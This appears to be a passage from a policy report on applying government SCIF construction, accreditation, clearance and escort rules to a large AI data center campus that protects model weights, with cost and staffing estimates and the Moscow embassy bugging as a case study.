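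The SL5 Standard may not allow such training. It confines each Weight Enclave to one physical facility and forbids direct network connections between enclaves, so larger transfers must go on encrypted storage drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that separate sites could exchange training updates this way once a day. The draft doesn't settle whether eight buildings on one campus count as a single facility. If they don't, each training run would have to fit within one building's 55,000 accelerators or do without a direct network link to the others. A company that plans to follow the standard needs to know which applies before deciding how large to make each building.

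## Construction security, cost and schedule

Alarms and access controls protect a data hall only once it is finished. If a worker buries a listening device in the floor slab during construction, it is already inside the perimeter when the alarms are turned on, and it may keep working for as long as the building stands. Hyde (1990), then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, told Congress in *Embassy Moscow* that technicians had recently removed microphones from the US consulate in Leningrad that had apparently been there for decades and still worked. The SCIF rules therefore cover the construction site as well as the finished room.

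### The bugged embassy in Moscow

In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other sites for new embassies, and in 1972 they settled terms that let Soviet workers build the American one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that construction began in 1979 with concrete parts that Soviet workers had cast off site without American supervision. At the site, 20 to 30 US Navy construction sailors watched more than 800 Soviet workers. The American blueprints labeled the offices by name, so the builders knew which rooms would be sensitive.

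The Soviet Union was far more careful when building its own embassy in Washington. About 30 of its staff watched about 100 American workers, and it accepted only concrete poured on site.

In 1982 a team from the National Security Agency found security weaknesses throughout the Moscow building. Workers had turned steel reinforcing bars into transmitters and hidden a power source inside a wall. They had also thrown loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete to confuse detectors. The United States stopped work on August 17, 1985, when the office building was 65 percent complete.

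Removing the devices proved impractical. According to Hyde, many were inside structural parts, and engineers worried that further digging would weaken the building. In December 1991 the head of the KGB gave the US ambassador the plans for the bugs, but the ambassador replied that people would assume the KGB had held back a quarter of them.

The government eventually replaced only the upper floors. Contractors with Top Secret clearances took the eight-story building down to its sixth-floor slab and built four new floors and a penthouse. Armed US guards escorted the materials from Finland. Work began in September 1997, and the embassy opened in May 2000 at a total cost of more than $370 million. The State Department had originally expected the whole complex to cost $75 million to $100 million, according to *Overseas Construction* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

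### The construction security plan

Every SCIF project needs a construction security plan. The site security manager writes it, and the accrediting official must approve it before anyone awards a construction contract. Under the Tech Spec, the plan covers who may enter the site, how the owner protects the drawings, and any searches of people and vehicles. The manager inspects the site periodically and has three business days to report a violation to the accrediting official.

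Approval just before the contract can come too late to budget for the security measures. Cofer and Rau (2022) point out in *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*, a training course for Navy engineers, that the military locks its construction budgets three years before work starts. They call for a preliminary plan early enough to shape the budget. The Department of Defense also tells designers not to identify SCIFs on construction drawings, which avoids the mistake made with the Moscow blueprints. Designers can use a vague label such as "controlled area" instead.

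The rules are much stricter abroad. The right-hand column below applies to SCIFs outside diplomatic compounds, which have additional rules.

| | Inside the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| General construction | US companies using citizens or other "US persons"; others only with precautions | US companies using citizens; some exceptions on military sites |
| Finish work, such as closing up walls | No special clearance | Secret clearance where the technical threat is low or medium, Top Secret elsewhere |
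| Alarm installation | For military SCIFs, citizens who have passed a trustworthiness check | Top Secret clearance, or Secret clearance with an escort |
| Surveillance technicians | Only if the accrediting official wants them | Normally required if workers lack clearances |
| Guards | Optional | Required |
| Building materials | Ordinary purchasing, unless the official adds controls | Controlled purchasing, shipping and storage |

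US persons include permanent residents and some others with legal protection, such as refugees. Many people with temporary work permits don't qualify, so an employer's usual identity check isn't enough to confirm that someone is a US person. Federal law also restricts employers from hiring based on citizenship, so a company without a government contract should get legal advice before it limits a site to citizens.

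Construction surveillance technicians have Top Secret clearances and training in surveillance and the building trades. They start watching uncleared workers when SCIF construction begins or when crews install the main utilities, whichever comes first. In countries with a high technical threat, they also watch the construction of neighboring offices and public areas. Cleared American guards control the gates and screen uncleared workers, vehicles and equipment.

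### Buying and storing materials

The overseas purchasing rules are meant to keep attackers from learning which materials will end up in a SCIF. When general building materials arrive, cleared US citizens can pick some at random for the SCIF, so someone who tampered with a few sheets of drywall could not direct them there. They may take up to 35 percent of the materials in countries with a low or medium threat and 25 percent elsewhere, or more if they can inspect each item.

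Materials that can be inspected on site may arrive by ordinary transport, as long as someone checks them before use. Anything else must travel with an approved courier or in a container that reveals tampering. If the courier loses sight of the shipment, the builder can't use those materials in the SCIF. Approved materials go into a locked storage area controlled by people with at least a Secret clearance.

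Random selection works best when the SCIF is a small part of a larger building. On the example campus, the protected halls would use most of the materials, so there would be little ordinary stock to choose from. The company would have to rely more on inspection and secure shipping.

### Workers and equipment on a gigawatt campus

A campus this large would need thousands of construction workers. Thorpe (2026), in *Data Center Construction Boom Continues*, cites an industry coalition's estimate that 2,788 planned US data centers will create 4.7 million temporary construction-related jobs. That averages about 1,700 jobs per data center, although some may be off site and most of the projects are presumably smaller than a gigawatt. A peak of 5,000 workers is a reasonable assumption for the example campus.

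Watching 5,000 workers would take 125 to 190 people at the ratio the Americans used in Moscow, or 1,500 at the ratio the Soviets used in Washington. Even the smaller number would be hard to find if they all needed a Top Secret clearance and training in construction. A hostile government wouldn't be supplying the entire workforce for a US campus, so it makes more sense to concentrate surveillance on the work that would be hardest to check later.

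Keeping track of employers would also be difficult. Thorpe names four contractors or joint ventures at Vantage's Lighthouse campus in Wisconsin and three at Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and both lists may be incomplete. Each firm may also bring its own subcontractors. The site security manager would need a single badge system and a single list of workers covering all of these firms, and the authority to remove people from the site.

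Prefabricated modules save time because a factory can assemble a power room or cooling unit while crews pour the foundations. But an inspector can't easily see inside a finished module, which was also the problem with the precast concrete at the US embassy in Moscow. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center applies its standards to prefabricated SCIFs wherever they are built. For modules that will sit inside the boundary, the company should send inspectors to the factory before workers close the panels, then seal each module for shipping.

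Manufacturers often build large transformers and switchgear to order, so a buyer can't pick an imported unit at random from a shelf. If the transformers are outside the wall, as proposed earlier, they can't directly expose the weights, and a company worried mainly about theft could buy them normally. The filters and breakers inside the wall need more care. An altered filter could let through the signals it should block, so engineers should test each filter after delivery.

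### What must start with the foundations

The overseas rules separate general construction from finish work. Cofer and Rau count foundations, structure and the outer shell as general construction, but not secure-area doors or utility work that penetrates the secure area. A US campus could use the same division, which would let the company use an ordinary workforce for most of the campus and a smaller, vetted one inside the halls.

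Some measures still have to begin with the first excavation, because later work covers the evidence:

| Stage | What becomes hard to inspect | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| Design and contracts | Who has seen the layout | Approved plan, restricted drawings, neutral room names |
| Trenches and floor slabs | Buried pipes, conduits and reinforcing steel | Inspection before each pour, then surveillance until crews cover the work |
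| Structure and roof | Hollow steel members and precast parts | Factory inspection or checks on arrival |
| Protected halls | Wall cavities, seals and openings | Vetted workers, controlled materials, photographs |
| Outside power and cooling plant | Little that could expose weights | Ordinary site security, with more inspection if sabotage is a concern |

A surveillance team could watch crews pour the floor slabs without staying for the whole project. The eight buildings have 160,000 square meters of floor. If the slabs are 30 centimeters thick, they need 48,000 cubic meters of concrete, which crews would take 96 working days to pour at 500 cubic meters a day.

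The Moscow embassy offers some support for relaxing the rules on foundations, since the U.S. government kept the Soviet-built lower floors and put sensitive work above them. Hyde reports that critics worried about reusing even the foundation, while officials calculated that they could minimize the risk. However, a data hall's racks may stand directly on the slab, so distance would protect them less.

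The key-server room deserves the strictest construction security because keys are much easier than weights to steal by radio. The company could build this room last, inside a finished hall, with cleared workers and inspected materials. Because the room is small, the company could afford to apply the overseas rules there.

### Cost per square foot

Public cost figures for SCIFs are scarce. The Cipher Brief cites an undated estimate of $1,000 per square foot for a 200-square-foot SCIF, before testing and accreditation. The estimate comes from Adamo Security, a company that builds and sells SCIFs. The data center figures below are announced costs from Thorpe, as of February 2026, divided by floor area and planned capacity.

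| Project | Cost | Floor area | Per square foot | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small SCIF (builder's estimate) | $200,000 | 200 sq ft | $1,000 | Not applicable |
| Vantage Frontier, Texas | $25 billion | 3.7 million sq ft | $6,800 | $18 million |
| Vantage Lighthouse, Wisconsin | $15 billion | 2.5 million sq ft | $6,000 | $17 million |
| Compass Meridian, Mississippi | $10 billion | 2 million sq ft | $5,000 | $31 million |

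The AI campuses cost five to seven times as much per square foot as the small SCIF. This doesn't mean SCIF construction is cheap, because a data center's cost includes heavy power and cooling equipment, and it is unclear whether the announced totals also include computers.

A rough estimate for the example campus can be based on surface area. A SCIF 10 feet by 20 feet with a 10-foot ceiling has 1,000 square feet of walls, floor and ceiling, so the builder's price of $1,000 per square foot of floor equals $200 per square foot of surface. The eight buildings have about 3.9 million square feet of surface, which would cost $770 million at that rate. Applying the $1,000 price to their floor area instead gives $1.7 billion.

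At $17 million per megawatt, the whole campus would cost $17 billion, so SCIF construction would add 5 to 10 percent. Both estimates may be too high, because a small room spreads the cost of its door, lock and alarm over very little area, and a large building's concrete floor may already be strong enough. But they probably don't cover a full metal enclosure. Surveillance would add another $110 million or so over three years of work if it took 150 technicians at $250,000 each per year.

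### Build times

Delay could cost more than the SCIF construction itself. If the company pays 8 percent a year on $17 billion, a nearly finished campus that sits idle costs about $113 million a month. Seven months of delay would then cost as much as the lower estimate for that construction, without counting the lost use of the computers.

| Project | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Moscow embassy, first attempt | 65 percent of the office building | 6 years |
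| Moscow embassy, rebuilding | Four floors and a penthouse | 32 months |
| US military construction | From locked budget to start of work | 3 years |
| Vantage Lighthouse | 2.5 million square feet | About 3 years, from 2025 to 2028 (planned) |

These projects are too different to compare their building speeds directly, and disputes with the Soviet contractor slowed the first one. But the table shows that a military project may wait as long for construction to start as Vantage expects to spend building its entire campus.

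A private company can avoid the military budget cycle, but if it has a government sponsor, the accrediting official must still approve the final design before SCIF construction starts. The Navy also requires separate contracts for design and construction when a whole building is a SCIF, so designers must finish before builders bid. Commercial developers often save time by starting construction before the design is complete. The example campus could recover some of that time by using one design for all eight buildings, since the official would have few differences to review after the first building.

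### Why retrofitting costs more

Security changes are expensive once construction has started. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987) reports that 80 modifications to the American firms' contracts added about $10.9 million, and that security improvements cost the most.

Keeping part of an untrusted building may save little. In 1990 Hyde gave estimates of $202 million for replacing the top three floors of the U.S. embassy in Moscow and $270 million for demolishing and rebuilding all eight. Finishing the existing building and adding a secure annex would have cost $320 million to $350 million. He warned that such projections were unreliable. GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990) found that the $270 million figure could be too low, partly because the design was incomplete.

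A SCIF renovation in the United States needs barriers between the construction workers and any classified work nearby. Abroad, builders who expand a SCIF into space without Secret-level controls must strip that space as far as possible, and specialists must search it for listening devices. The Tech Spec doesn't require this demolition in domestic projects, but a company that converted an ordinary data hall would find it just as hard to see inside the walls and floor.

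The work is even more expensive once the computers are running, because closing a hall means losing its computing time. If each of a hall's 13,800 accelerators is worth $2 an hour, closing one hall for a month costs about $20 million. Closing all 32 halls for two months each would cost about $1.3 billion, on top of the construction work. A company that may want a SCIF later could avoid much of this expense by building solid walls up to the roof deck, grouping the pipe and cable openings, and keeping inspection records from the first concrete pour.

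## Obtaining and keeping accreditation

An official accredits a SCIF by issuing a letter on behalf of the head of an intelligence agency. The best public account of how to obtain accreditation is the Department of Defense's *Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) Administrative Security Manual* (2012). It covers the military services and the contractors whose SCIFs the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) accredits. It doesn't apply to the National Security Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, although ICD 705 binds all three.

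### From a stated need to a signed letter

To begin the process, the organization that wants a SCIF submits a request that lists the kinds of SCI it needs and certifies that it can staff and fund the SCIF for as long as it exists. A senior security or intelligence official then decides whether to grant concept approval, which certifies that there is a clear operational requirement and that no existing SCIF could meet it. The Navy's construction command, NAVFAC (2022), states that an organization cannot have a SCIF without concept approval.

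Contractors need concept approval too, normally with a DD Form 254, which sets out the security requirements of a classified contract. Officials must review the project's long-term security risks before anyone buys or leases a building. An AI company that sought a sponsor after acquiring its campus would have missed this review.

The organization that requested the SCIF then appoints a site security manager, according to a second briefing by NAVFAC (2022). The accrediting official is determined by the sponsoring agency, not chosen by the requesting organization. For SCIFs under the Defense Department manual, an office within DIA fills this role. During the design review that follows, the official checks the plans and a CTTA decides whether the design must include protection against stray signals.

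The fixed facility checklist is the main record of what the builder built. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's Tech Spec requires it to identify any power and environmental control systems inside the SCIF, every outside connection to them, and all arrangements for remote maintenance. An office has few of these, but listing those in a data hall could take many pages. Adamo Security's *Which documents you need for your accreditation package and best practices* adds construction photographs and a plan showing the size and treatment of every opening in the perimeter. The TEMPEST checklist comes with scale maps of the SCIF.

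Finally, the accrediting official or a designee inspects the SCIF and reviews its operating procedures and emergency plan. The official may also order a search for listening devices. Under ODNI's ICS 705-2, the letter of accreditation states whether the SCIF has open or closed storage, whether people may discuss SCI there, and which waivers apply. Adamo Security reports that, since March 2022, any expiration date depends on when the contract is expected to end, and that a contractor must request an extension at least 30 days before then. The Marine Corps (2024) cites an edition of ICS 705-2 dated March 2022.

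### Delays and the supply of accredited space

Stolley and colleagues say accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months, but they don't explain how they arrived at this figure or how much of that time overlaps with construction. The overlap affects the cost of the delay because, at the financing cost assumed earlier, each finished but idle building on the example campus would cost about $14 million a month. If the whole process came after construction, the delay would cost $170 million to $255 million per building. If only the last three months came after construction, it would cost about $42 million.

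The same lawyers predicted higher rents for accredited space and longer waits for approval. Those predictions are less reliable because they depend on the shielding rules that ODNI does not appear to have issued. Disputes between agencies over sharing existing SCIFs are a better-documented problem.

### Approval of the room and of its computers

Accreditation covers the physical space. A separate official must authorize the computer systems under another directive, ICD 503, normally after the room is accredited. A data hall could therefore pass inspection before it contains any racks. The accreditation letter would show that the walls, locks and alarms meet the standard, but not that the network is configured safely.

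The two approvals would also change at different rates, because new racks alter the computer system every month even if the walls stay the same. A company therefore needs to agree on separate procedures with the two officials and schedule time for both.

### Mitigations and waivers

Many SCIF rules are recommendations, usually worded with "should" or "may", and the accrediting official can approve a different approach. Requirements use words such as "shall" or "must". If a builder can't meet a requirement, the first option is a mitigation, another method that protects the SCIF equally well. The official must approve it, and the builder records it in the fixed facility checklist. Some equipment has no substitute, so a builder can't, for example, replace the government-approved combination lock with an untested one.

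If no mitigation will work, the project needs a waiver. The request must explain why the builder can't meet the requirement, what other protections would reduce the risk, how a refusal would affect the mission, and when the SCIF will comply. The Department of Defense normally grants waivers for no more than a year and reviews permanent ones annually.

This is a poor fit for a large opening in a concrete wall that will be there for decades. Data hall designers should try hard to find mitigations instead, because waivers also release other agencies from their duty to accept the SCIF.

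### Sharing a SCIF between agencies

Even if a SCIF has no waivers, a second agency needs a co-use agreement with the accrediting agency before moving in, or a joint-use agreement if it also wants to use that agency's computers. An agency that installed its own racks in a spare hall would need a co-use agreement, but if it ran a model on the accrediting agency's accelerators, it would need a joint-use agreement, which also requires approval from the official responsible for those computers.

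The tenant accepts the existing accreditation and normally pays for any changes it needs. In a contractor's SCIF, each contract needs its own agreement with an end date, so a company with three contracts from each of five agencies would need 15 agreements. Even to prepare a proposal for another agency, the contractor needs a government sponsor and the approval of both agencies.

### Changes after accreditation

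The security officer inspects the SCIF every year and sends the results to the accrediting official. The government reviews the SCIF at least every five years, or sooner if the threat or the building changes. The security officer must immediately report any change that affects security.

ODNI requires reaccreditation after "major modifications" but doesn't define them. It also requires reaccreditation when the threat or the sensitivity of the work changes. For a growing data center, a reasonable reading would be:

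| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| Replacing an accelerator | Existing operating procedures cover it |
| Adding racks to existing power and cooling | Update to the computer authorization, and perhaps a TEMPEST review |
| Running a new pipe or cable through the perimeter | Immediate notice, a revised plan of openings and a check of the seal |
| Adding a power feed or an outside control connection | Immediate notice, a revised checklist and a TEMPEST review |
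| Merging halls or changing from closed to open storage | Probably reaccreditation |
| Creating a compartmented area inside the SCIF | Separate approval for that area only |

Reaccreditation applies the standards in force at the time. If the next Tech Spec requires radio-frequency shielding, a company that merged two finished halls might have to shield both.

The best way to avoid monthly changes to the perimeter is to install all the pipe sleeves and conduits for the full building before the first inspection, then seal the unused ones. The Tech Spec allows spare fiber to stay in place if it is disconnected, capped and labeled. Connecting a new pipe or power feed would still require notice. Since the accrediting official has to approve the SCIF's operating procedures, the company could ask to include a standard procedure for these connections, so that each one would need only a short report.

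If serious problems lead the official to suspend the accreditation, the occupants must close the SCIF and move all SCI to another one. Unlike an office, which can move its papers, a building with 55,000 accelerators has nowhere to move its work. At $2 per accelerator-hour, each day of closure would cost $2.6 million.

### Approving halls, buildings or a repeated design

Accrediting each hall separately would limit that loss to about $660,000 a day, and the first hall could open while crews finished the others. But the campus would have 32 each of letters, checklists and annual inspections. If each SCIF needed two waivers, officials would have to review 64 waivers a year, compared with 16 if each of the eight buildings were a single SCIF.

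Reusing a standard design would save time mainly at the design stage. If the first review took ten weeks and each later one took two, eight buildings would need 24 weeks of review instead of 80. The accrediting official would still have to inspect each building, because ICS 705-2 provides for accrediting individual SCIFs, not designs. Any flaw in the shared design would also appear in all eight buildings.

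For the example campus, the most practical plan is one design with a separate accreditation letter for each building. The company should get a separate letter for each hall only if a building will fill so slowly that its first hall would otherwise sit idle for months. If a building-wide SCIF opened with unfinished halls, construction crews would have to be escorted or kept behind solid barriers, and each new hall might trigger reaccreditation.

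### Why a company can't apply on its own

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence limits ICD 705 to facilities that handle SCI, so a request from a company with no classified contract would fail at concept approval, however strong its building was. Approvals for less sensitive classified work also depend on contracts. For example, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' security, uses a form for temporary open storage areas, *Interim Open Storage Approval* (2022), that has fields for the prime contract's number and expiration date.

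A sponsored contract is the only substitute that can lead to real accreditation. An agency that hired the company to run a model on intelligence data could sponsor a hall for that work. The agency would have little reason to sponsor seven other buildings that train commercial models, and the hall's accreditation could expire with the contract. The company could still copy the hall's design and procedures elsewhere on the campus.

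Leasing an accredited SCIF might avoid construction, but the tenant still needs sponsorship, government work and permission to use the space. Stolley and colleagues advise tenants to settle who pays for future upgrades and whether they can leave if an upgrade proves impossible. An office SCIF could hold a few key servers but wouldn't have enough power for a training cluster.

A company could also hire an independent certifier, such as a firm of former accrediting officials, to inspect its buildings against the Tech Spec. No agency would have to accept the result, but someone other than the builder would have checked the work, and the company could show the certificate to customers. That would be harder with a real SCIF because the Department of Defense restricts disclosure of a SCIF's full address and its identity as a SCIF.

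### Self-certification under the SL5 Standard

The SL5 Standard lets a company approve its own facility, with its chief security officer or site security manager taking the accrediting official's place. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether self-approval gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

The main argument for self-certification is that a company can use it without a sponsor. It may also be faster. The task force behind the standard wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, while government accreditation typically takes 12 to 18 months. The company could also adapt rules that make little sense in a data hall, such as the ban on cameras, without requesting a waiver. Finally, the company has a strong interest in protecting its most valuable asset.

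But if a foreign government used stolen weights for cyberattacks, the victims would bear much of the harm, so a company might spend too little on preventing theft. Its security chief would also be under pressure to open a building that costs $14 million for each month it sits idle. Government officials can consult classified threat assessments that a private security chief may never see.

The draft SL5 Standard makes this conflict of interest worse by letting the site security manager both oversee security during construction and certify the facility. Under the government's rules, the manager does the first job and the accrediting official does the second.

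Government SCIFs rely on self-inspection every year, but an outside official decides whether to open a SCIF and can later close it. A company could reproduce part of this arrangement by barring the site security manager from certifying the site, hiring an outside inspector, and requiring the inspector to report failures directly to the board.

### RAND's four models

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), by RAND researchers, considers who should check AI companies' security in general. It examines seven US security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and finds that a regime needs capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to verify and enforce compliance. Weakness in any of these led to lower compliance. Self-certification under the SL5 Standard has detailed requirements and a person in charge, but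 no independent verification or outside penalties.

The researchers propose three compliance regimes and a fourth model based on voluntary cooperation. The ratings are their own judgments:

| Model | Who checks | Consequence of failure | Security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Penalties or suspension of operations | High | High |
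| Authorization for federal use | An outside assessor, under a government program | Loss of authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An outside auditor and an industry committee | Public loss of certification | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Mainly the company | No formal penalty | Low | Low |

Authorization for federal use most resembles SCIF accreditation, but a company that doesn't want government business can ignore both. Industry certification would add the outside check that SL5 self-certification lacks, and it wouldn't require legislation. However, Mitch and colleagues expect that an industry body might weaken its standards to attract members.

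They suggest that strict, government-led standards may be justified if advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The SL5 Standard combines the most demanding security goal with the weakest form of verification. Government enforcement would fit that goal better but would need an act of Congress. In the meantime, outside certification is the better choice for a company without a sponsor. The government could strengthen this certification by giving AI companies more access to its penetration testers and personnel vetting, as Mitch and colleagues propose in their fourth model.

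## Clearances, escorts and contractor maintenance

After a data hall passes inspection, technicians have to keep going inside to repair equipment. At the failure rate estimated earlier, they would replace 109 accelerators a day on the example campus. Rules on visitors and escorts, which an office SCIF applies only occasionally, would therefore apply to much of the daily work.

### Who may enter alone

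Only people with access to SCI may move around a SCIF without an escort. To get that access, a person needs a sponsor, either an agency or a contractor with a classified contract, and must fill out a long questionnaire, the SF-86. Investigators then check the answers. A former CIA and National Security Agency official writes in Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust* that investigators may look into finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use, and interview neighbors, friends and relatives. The CIA also polygraphs its applicants.

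Next, an adjudicator decides whether the findings are acceptable. If they are, the agency briefs the person on the rules for each compartment, a step called indoctrination, and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement.

The government used to reinvestigate cleared people about every five years, but now it checks their records automatically and follows up on any alerts. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires anyone who lets another person into a SCIF to verify that the person has authorized access. Security staff must cancel access when someone transfers, leaves or loses approval.

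### How long a clearance takes

Official figures for 2026 range from 24 to 243 days because they measure different parts of the process and different groups of people. "High risk" here includes jobs that need a Top Secret clearance.

| What the figure measures | Days | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision to let someone start work | 24 | High-risk positions, April to June |
| Investigation only | 67 | Fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases, April to June |
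| Investigation only | 82 | All high-risk cases, April to June |
| Whole process | 148 | Fastest 90 percent of high-risk cases, January to March |
| Whole process for contractors | 243 | All initial Top Secret cases |

The first four figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The council oversees federal vetting, and its target for the whole process is 75 days. ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, reports the contractor figure from a presentation by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most investigations. That figure consists of 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate.

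A company running an AI campus should plan for clearances to take 243 days, or about eight months, because its staff would be contractors and it can't count on having only the fastest cases. Admission to compartments or a polygraph could lengthen the wait. Eight months already exceeds the SL5 task force's six-month target, so a company relying on government clearances would have to apply early.

According to the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), about 80 percent of workers can start their jobs after the preliminary decision, without waiting for the final one. But starting a job doesn't automatically give them access to SCI. In January 2025 President Trump authorized interim SCI access for White House staff for up to six months, but a data center operator can't assume similar treatment.

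These numbers are all somewhat uncertain. The council's main report puts the fastest 90 percent of high-risk investigations at 67 days, while its supplement gives 60 for the same quarter. *DCSA Processing Times*, a recruiting site's blog post, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found errors in 36 of the 42 ODNI timeliness statistics it sampled. GAO also concluded that agencies had missed their goals for nearly every phase of the clearance process, and that average times for initial Top Secret clearances rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The improvement in 2026 is therefore recent and may not last, since the supplement shows pending cases rising from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the summer.

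Hiring people who already have clearances is much faster. Within the Defense Department, accepting another office's vetting of someone takes up to two days. But a campus would compete with other defense contractors for these people. According to ClearanceJobs, an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can also stop someone from moving to a new contract, and industry has no reliable timeline for resolving one.

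### What citizenship rules mean for AI staff and vendors

ICD 704, ODNI's directive on eligibility for SCI, requires US citizenship, although the head of an intelligence agency can make an exception for a compelling need. A Department of Defense directive similarly reserves ordinary contractor clearances for citizens. Immigrants can get only a "limited access authorization", which doesn't cover SCI.

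The citizenship requirement for clearances would affect an AI company's researchers more than its electricians. AI companies recruit internationally, so a hall that ran a model on intelligence data would exclude some of the people who understood the model best. They could still work on commercial models in other buildings. If the model failed in the classified hall, a colleague with access would have to reproduce the fault outside with unclassified data so that they could help, or solve it without them.

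Vendor technicians can often work under escort, but the rules depend on what they are repairing. The Tech Spec requires US citizens to install the alarm system. People who maintain the alarm system's network inside a domestic SCIF must be US persons and need an escort. Technicians who work on telephone and unclassified computer systems need a clearance or an escort, and that rule doesn't mention citizenship. The official who authorizes the classified computers could set stricter terms for the racks, so the company should settle those terms before it signs a support contract. A vendor that promises a technician within four hours may not be able to send a US citizen that quickly.

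### An uncleared technician's visit

Suppose the chip vendor sends an uncleared specialist to fix a fault that the company's own staff can't. The vendor submits the person's name, citizenship, employer and reason for visiting in advance. Before approving the visit, the security officer asks an engineer to confirm from the machine's records that the fault is real.

A guard checks the technician's identification at the entrance. The technician leaves phones, watches and other personal electronics in a locker outside the perimeter. Staff members list and photograph the technician's hand tools or, better, lend the technician a set that never leaves the building.

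In an office, staff would put papers away and cover the screens before a visitor came in. The equivalent for an accelerator rack is to move its work elsewhere, clear the weights from memory and turn it off. Turning off all 72 accelerators for an hour would waste $144 of computing at $2 per accelerator-hour, or about $15,700 a day for all 109 replacements. Isolating only eight accelerators would cost $16 but leave running machines within the technician's reach, so turning off the whole rack is worth the extra money when the technician is a visitor.

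The escort stays with the technician from entry to exit, including during breaks. For maintenance of telephone and unclassified systems, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires escorts to be "technically knowledgeable" and to have SCI access. The same standard makes sense for maintenance of AI accelerators, because a guard with the right clearance but no computer training would have little idea what to look for.

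A diagnostic laptop needs the most control. Under the Tech Spec, people with SCI access keep custody of portable devices used for alarm maintenance and lock them in a protected room between jobs. An operator could do the same with its own diagnostic laptops for the racks, and check the vendor's software before installing it. The escort could also type the commands while the technician dictates them. This would be slow, but it would give the escort time to question each command.

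After a repair, staff count the tools, compare serial numbers with the work order and photograph the inside of the server before closing it. Staff keep the failed part so it can be erased or destroyed. The server restarts on an isolated network and rejoins the cluster only after staff have checked its firmware.

The vendor could avoid many visits by diagnosing faults remotely, but the Tech Spec limits this too. It allows remote work on supporting systems from another SCIF or an adjacent controlled area over an encrypted link, so an engineer at the vendor's headquarters wouldn't normally qualify. Staff could instead send the vendor the error logs after checking them for anything sensitive, such as keys or fragments of memory.

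### What an escort can see inside a server

An escort can notice a technician who opens the wrong rack, plugs in an unlisted device or pockets a storage drive, but software activity is much harder to observe. A diagnostic program may run thousands of commands while its screen shows a progress bar. At one gigabyte per second, a connected laptop could copy 3.6 terabytes in an hour, more than enough for a two-terabyte model, and the escort would see only a normal cable connection.

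A replacement board might arrive with an altered chip under its heat sink, and an honest technician could install it without knowing. An escort who understands the repair can ask why a test is necessary, but can't tell what firmware a chip contains by looking at it.

The better protection against these attacks is built into the machines. Thiergart and colleagues require accelerators in a Weight Enclave to reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, even if an attacker has full control of the server. The accelerators must also record measurements each time they start, so that staff can verify remotely which firmware is running. For the server's other components, their draft leaves startup checks to existing frameworks and company policy. The company would need to choose those checks before vendors began servicing the machines.

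A clearance makes it less likely that a technician wants to steal the weights, and an escort makes visible theft harder. A skilled technician who has passed vetting and means harm can defeat both. Pairing two cleared employees doesn't remove this risk, because one of them, like an escort, may not notice what the other's laptop is doing. The server should therefore contain no readable weights or keys when anyone opens it.

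### Which trades to train, clear or keep outside

A large site depends on several outside trades. The company can reduce the number of visitors by training its own staff and by using the layout proposed earlier, which leaves most of the power and cooling plant outside the boundary.

| Trade | Work that can stay outside | Work inside the boundary | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor | Fault analysis from checked logs, supply of parts | Replacing accelerators, unusual faults | Train company staff for replacements; clear or escort a few specialists |
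| Network | Links that carry only encrypted traffic | Switches, network cards, fiber | Train company staff |
| Cooling | Chillers, towers, outer pumps | Hoses, valves, leaks at the racks | Train staff for the racks; escort specialists for larger jobs |
| Electrical | Substation, transformers, generators | Breakers, filters, batteries | Employ and clear a small team of licensed electricians |
| Fire systems | Tanks and pumps | Detectors, valves, gas cylinders | Escort a contractor on scheduled visits |
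| Alarms | Monitoring station | Sensors and control unit | Clear the contractor's technicians, or escort them |

The case for in-house training is strongest for replacing accelerators, because the job is frequent and repetitive. It is weak for fire inspections, which happen on a schedule, may need a licensed contractor, and don't require anyone to open a server.

Emergency work is harder to plan for. The Tech Spec gives a technician four hours to begin repairing a failed alarm system, but a burst hose might need attention sooner. Each building therefore needs at least one qualified escort on duty at all times. Covering one position around the clock takes three shifts a day, or about five full-time employees if each works 220 shifts a year, so the eight buildings would need about 40. Escorts could also do repairs when no visitors were present, so the company wouldn't have to hire all 40 in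 addition to its repair crews.

### How many people the repairs would take

At one hour per replacement, two cleared employees working together would need 218 person-hours a day, or about 27 eight-hour shifts. An uncleared technician with two cleared employees would raise the total to 327. The time per replacement matters a great deal:

| Time per replacement | Two cleared employees | Uncleared technician and two cleared employees |
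|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 109 person-hours (14 shifts) | 164 person-hours (20 shifts) |
| 1 hour | 218 (27) | 327 (41) |
| 2 hours | 436 (55) | 654 (82) |
| 4 hours | 872 (109) | 1,308 (164) |

Filling 27 shifts every day of the year takes about 45 employees. If 15 percent of them left each year, the company would have to replace about seven and apply for the new employees' clearances roughly eight months ahead. Using outside technicians would add about 23 people for the cleared employees to watch, without reducing the number of cleared employees needed. At the low end of the earlier failure estimate, 36 hardware replacements a day, two-person crews would need nine shifts a day.

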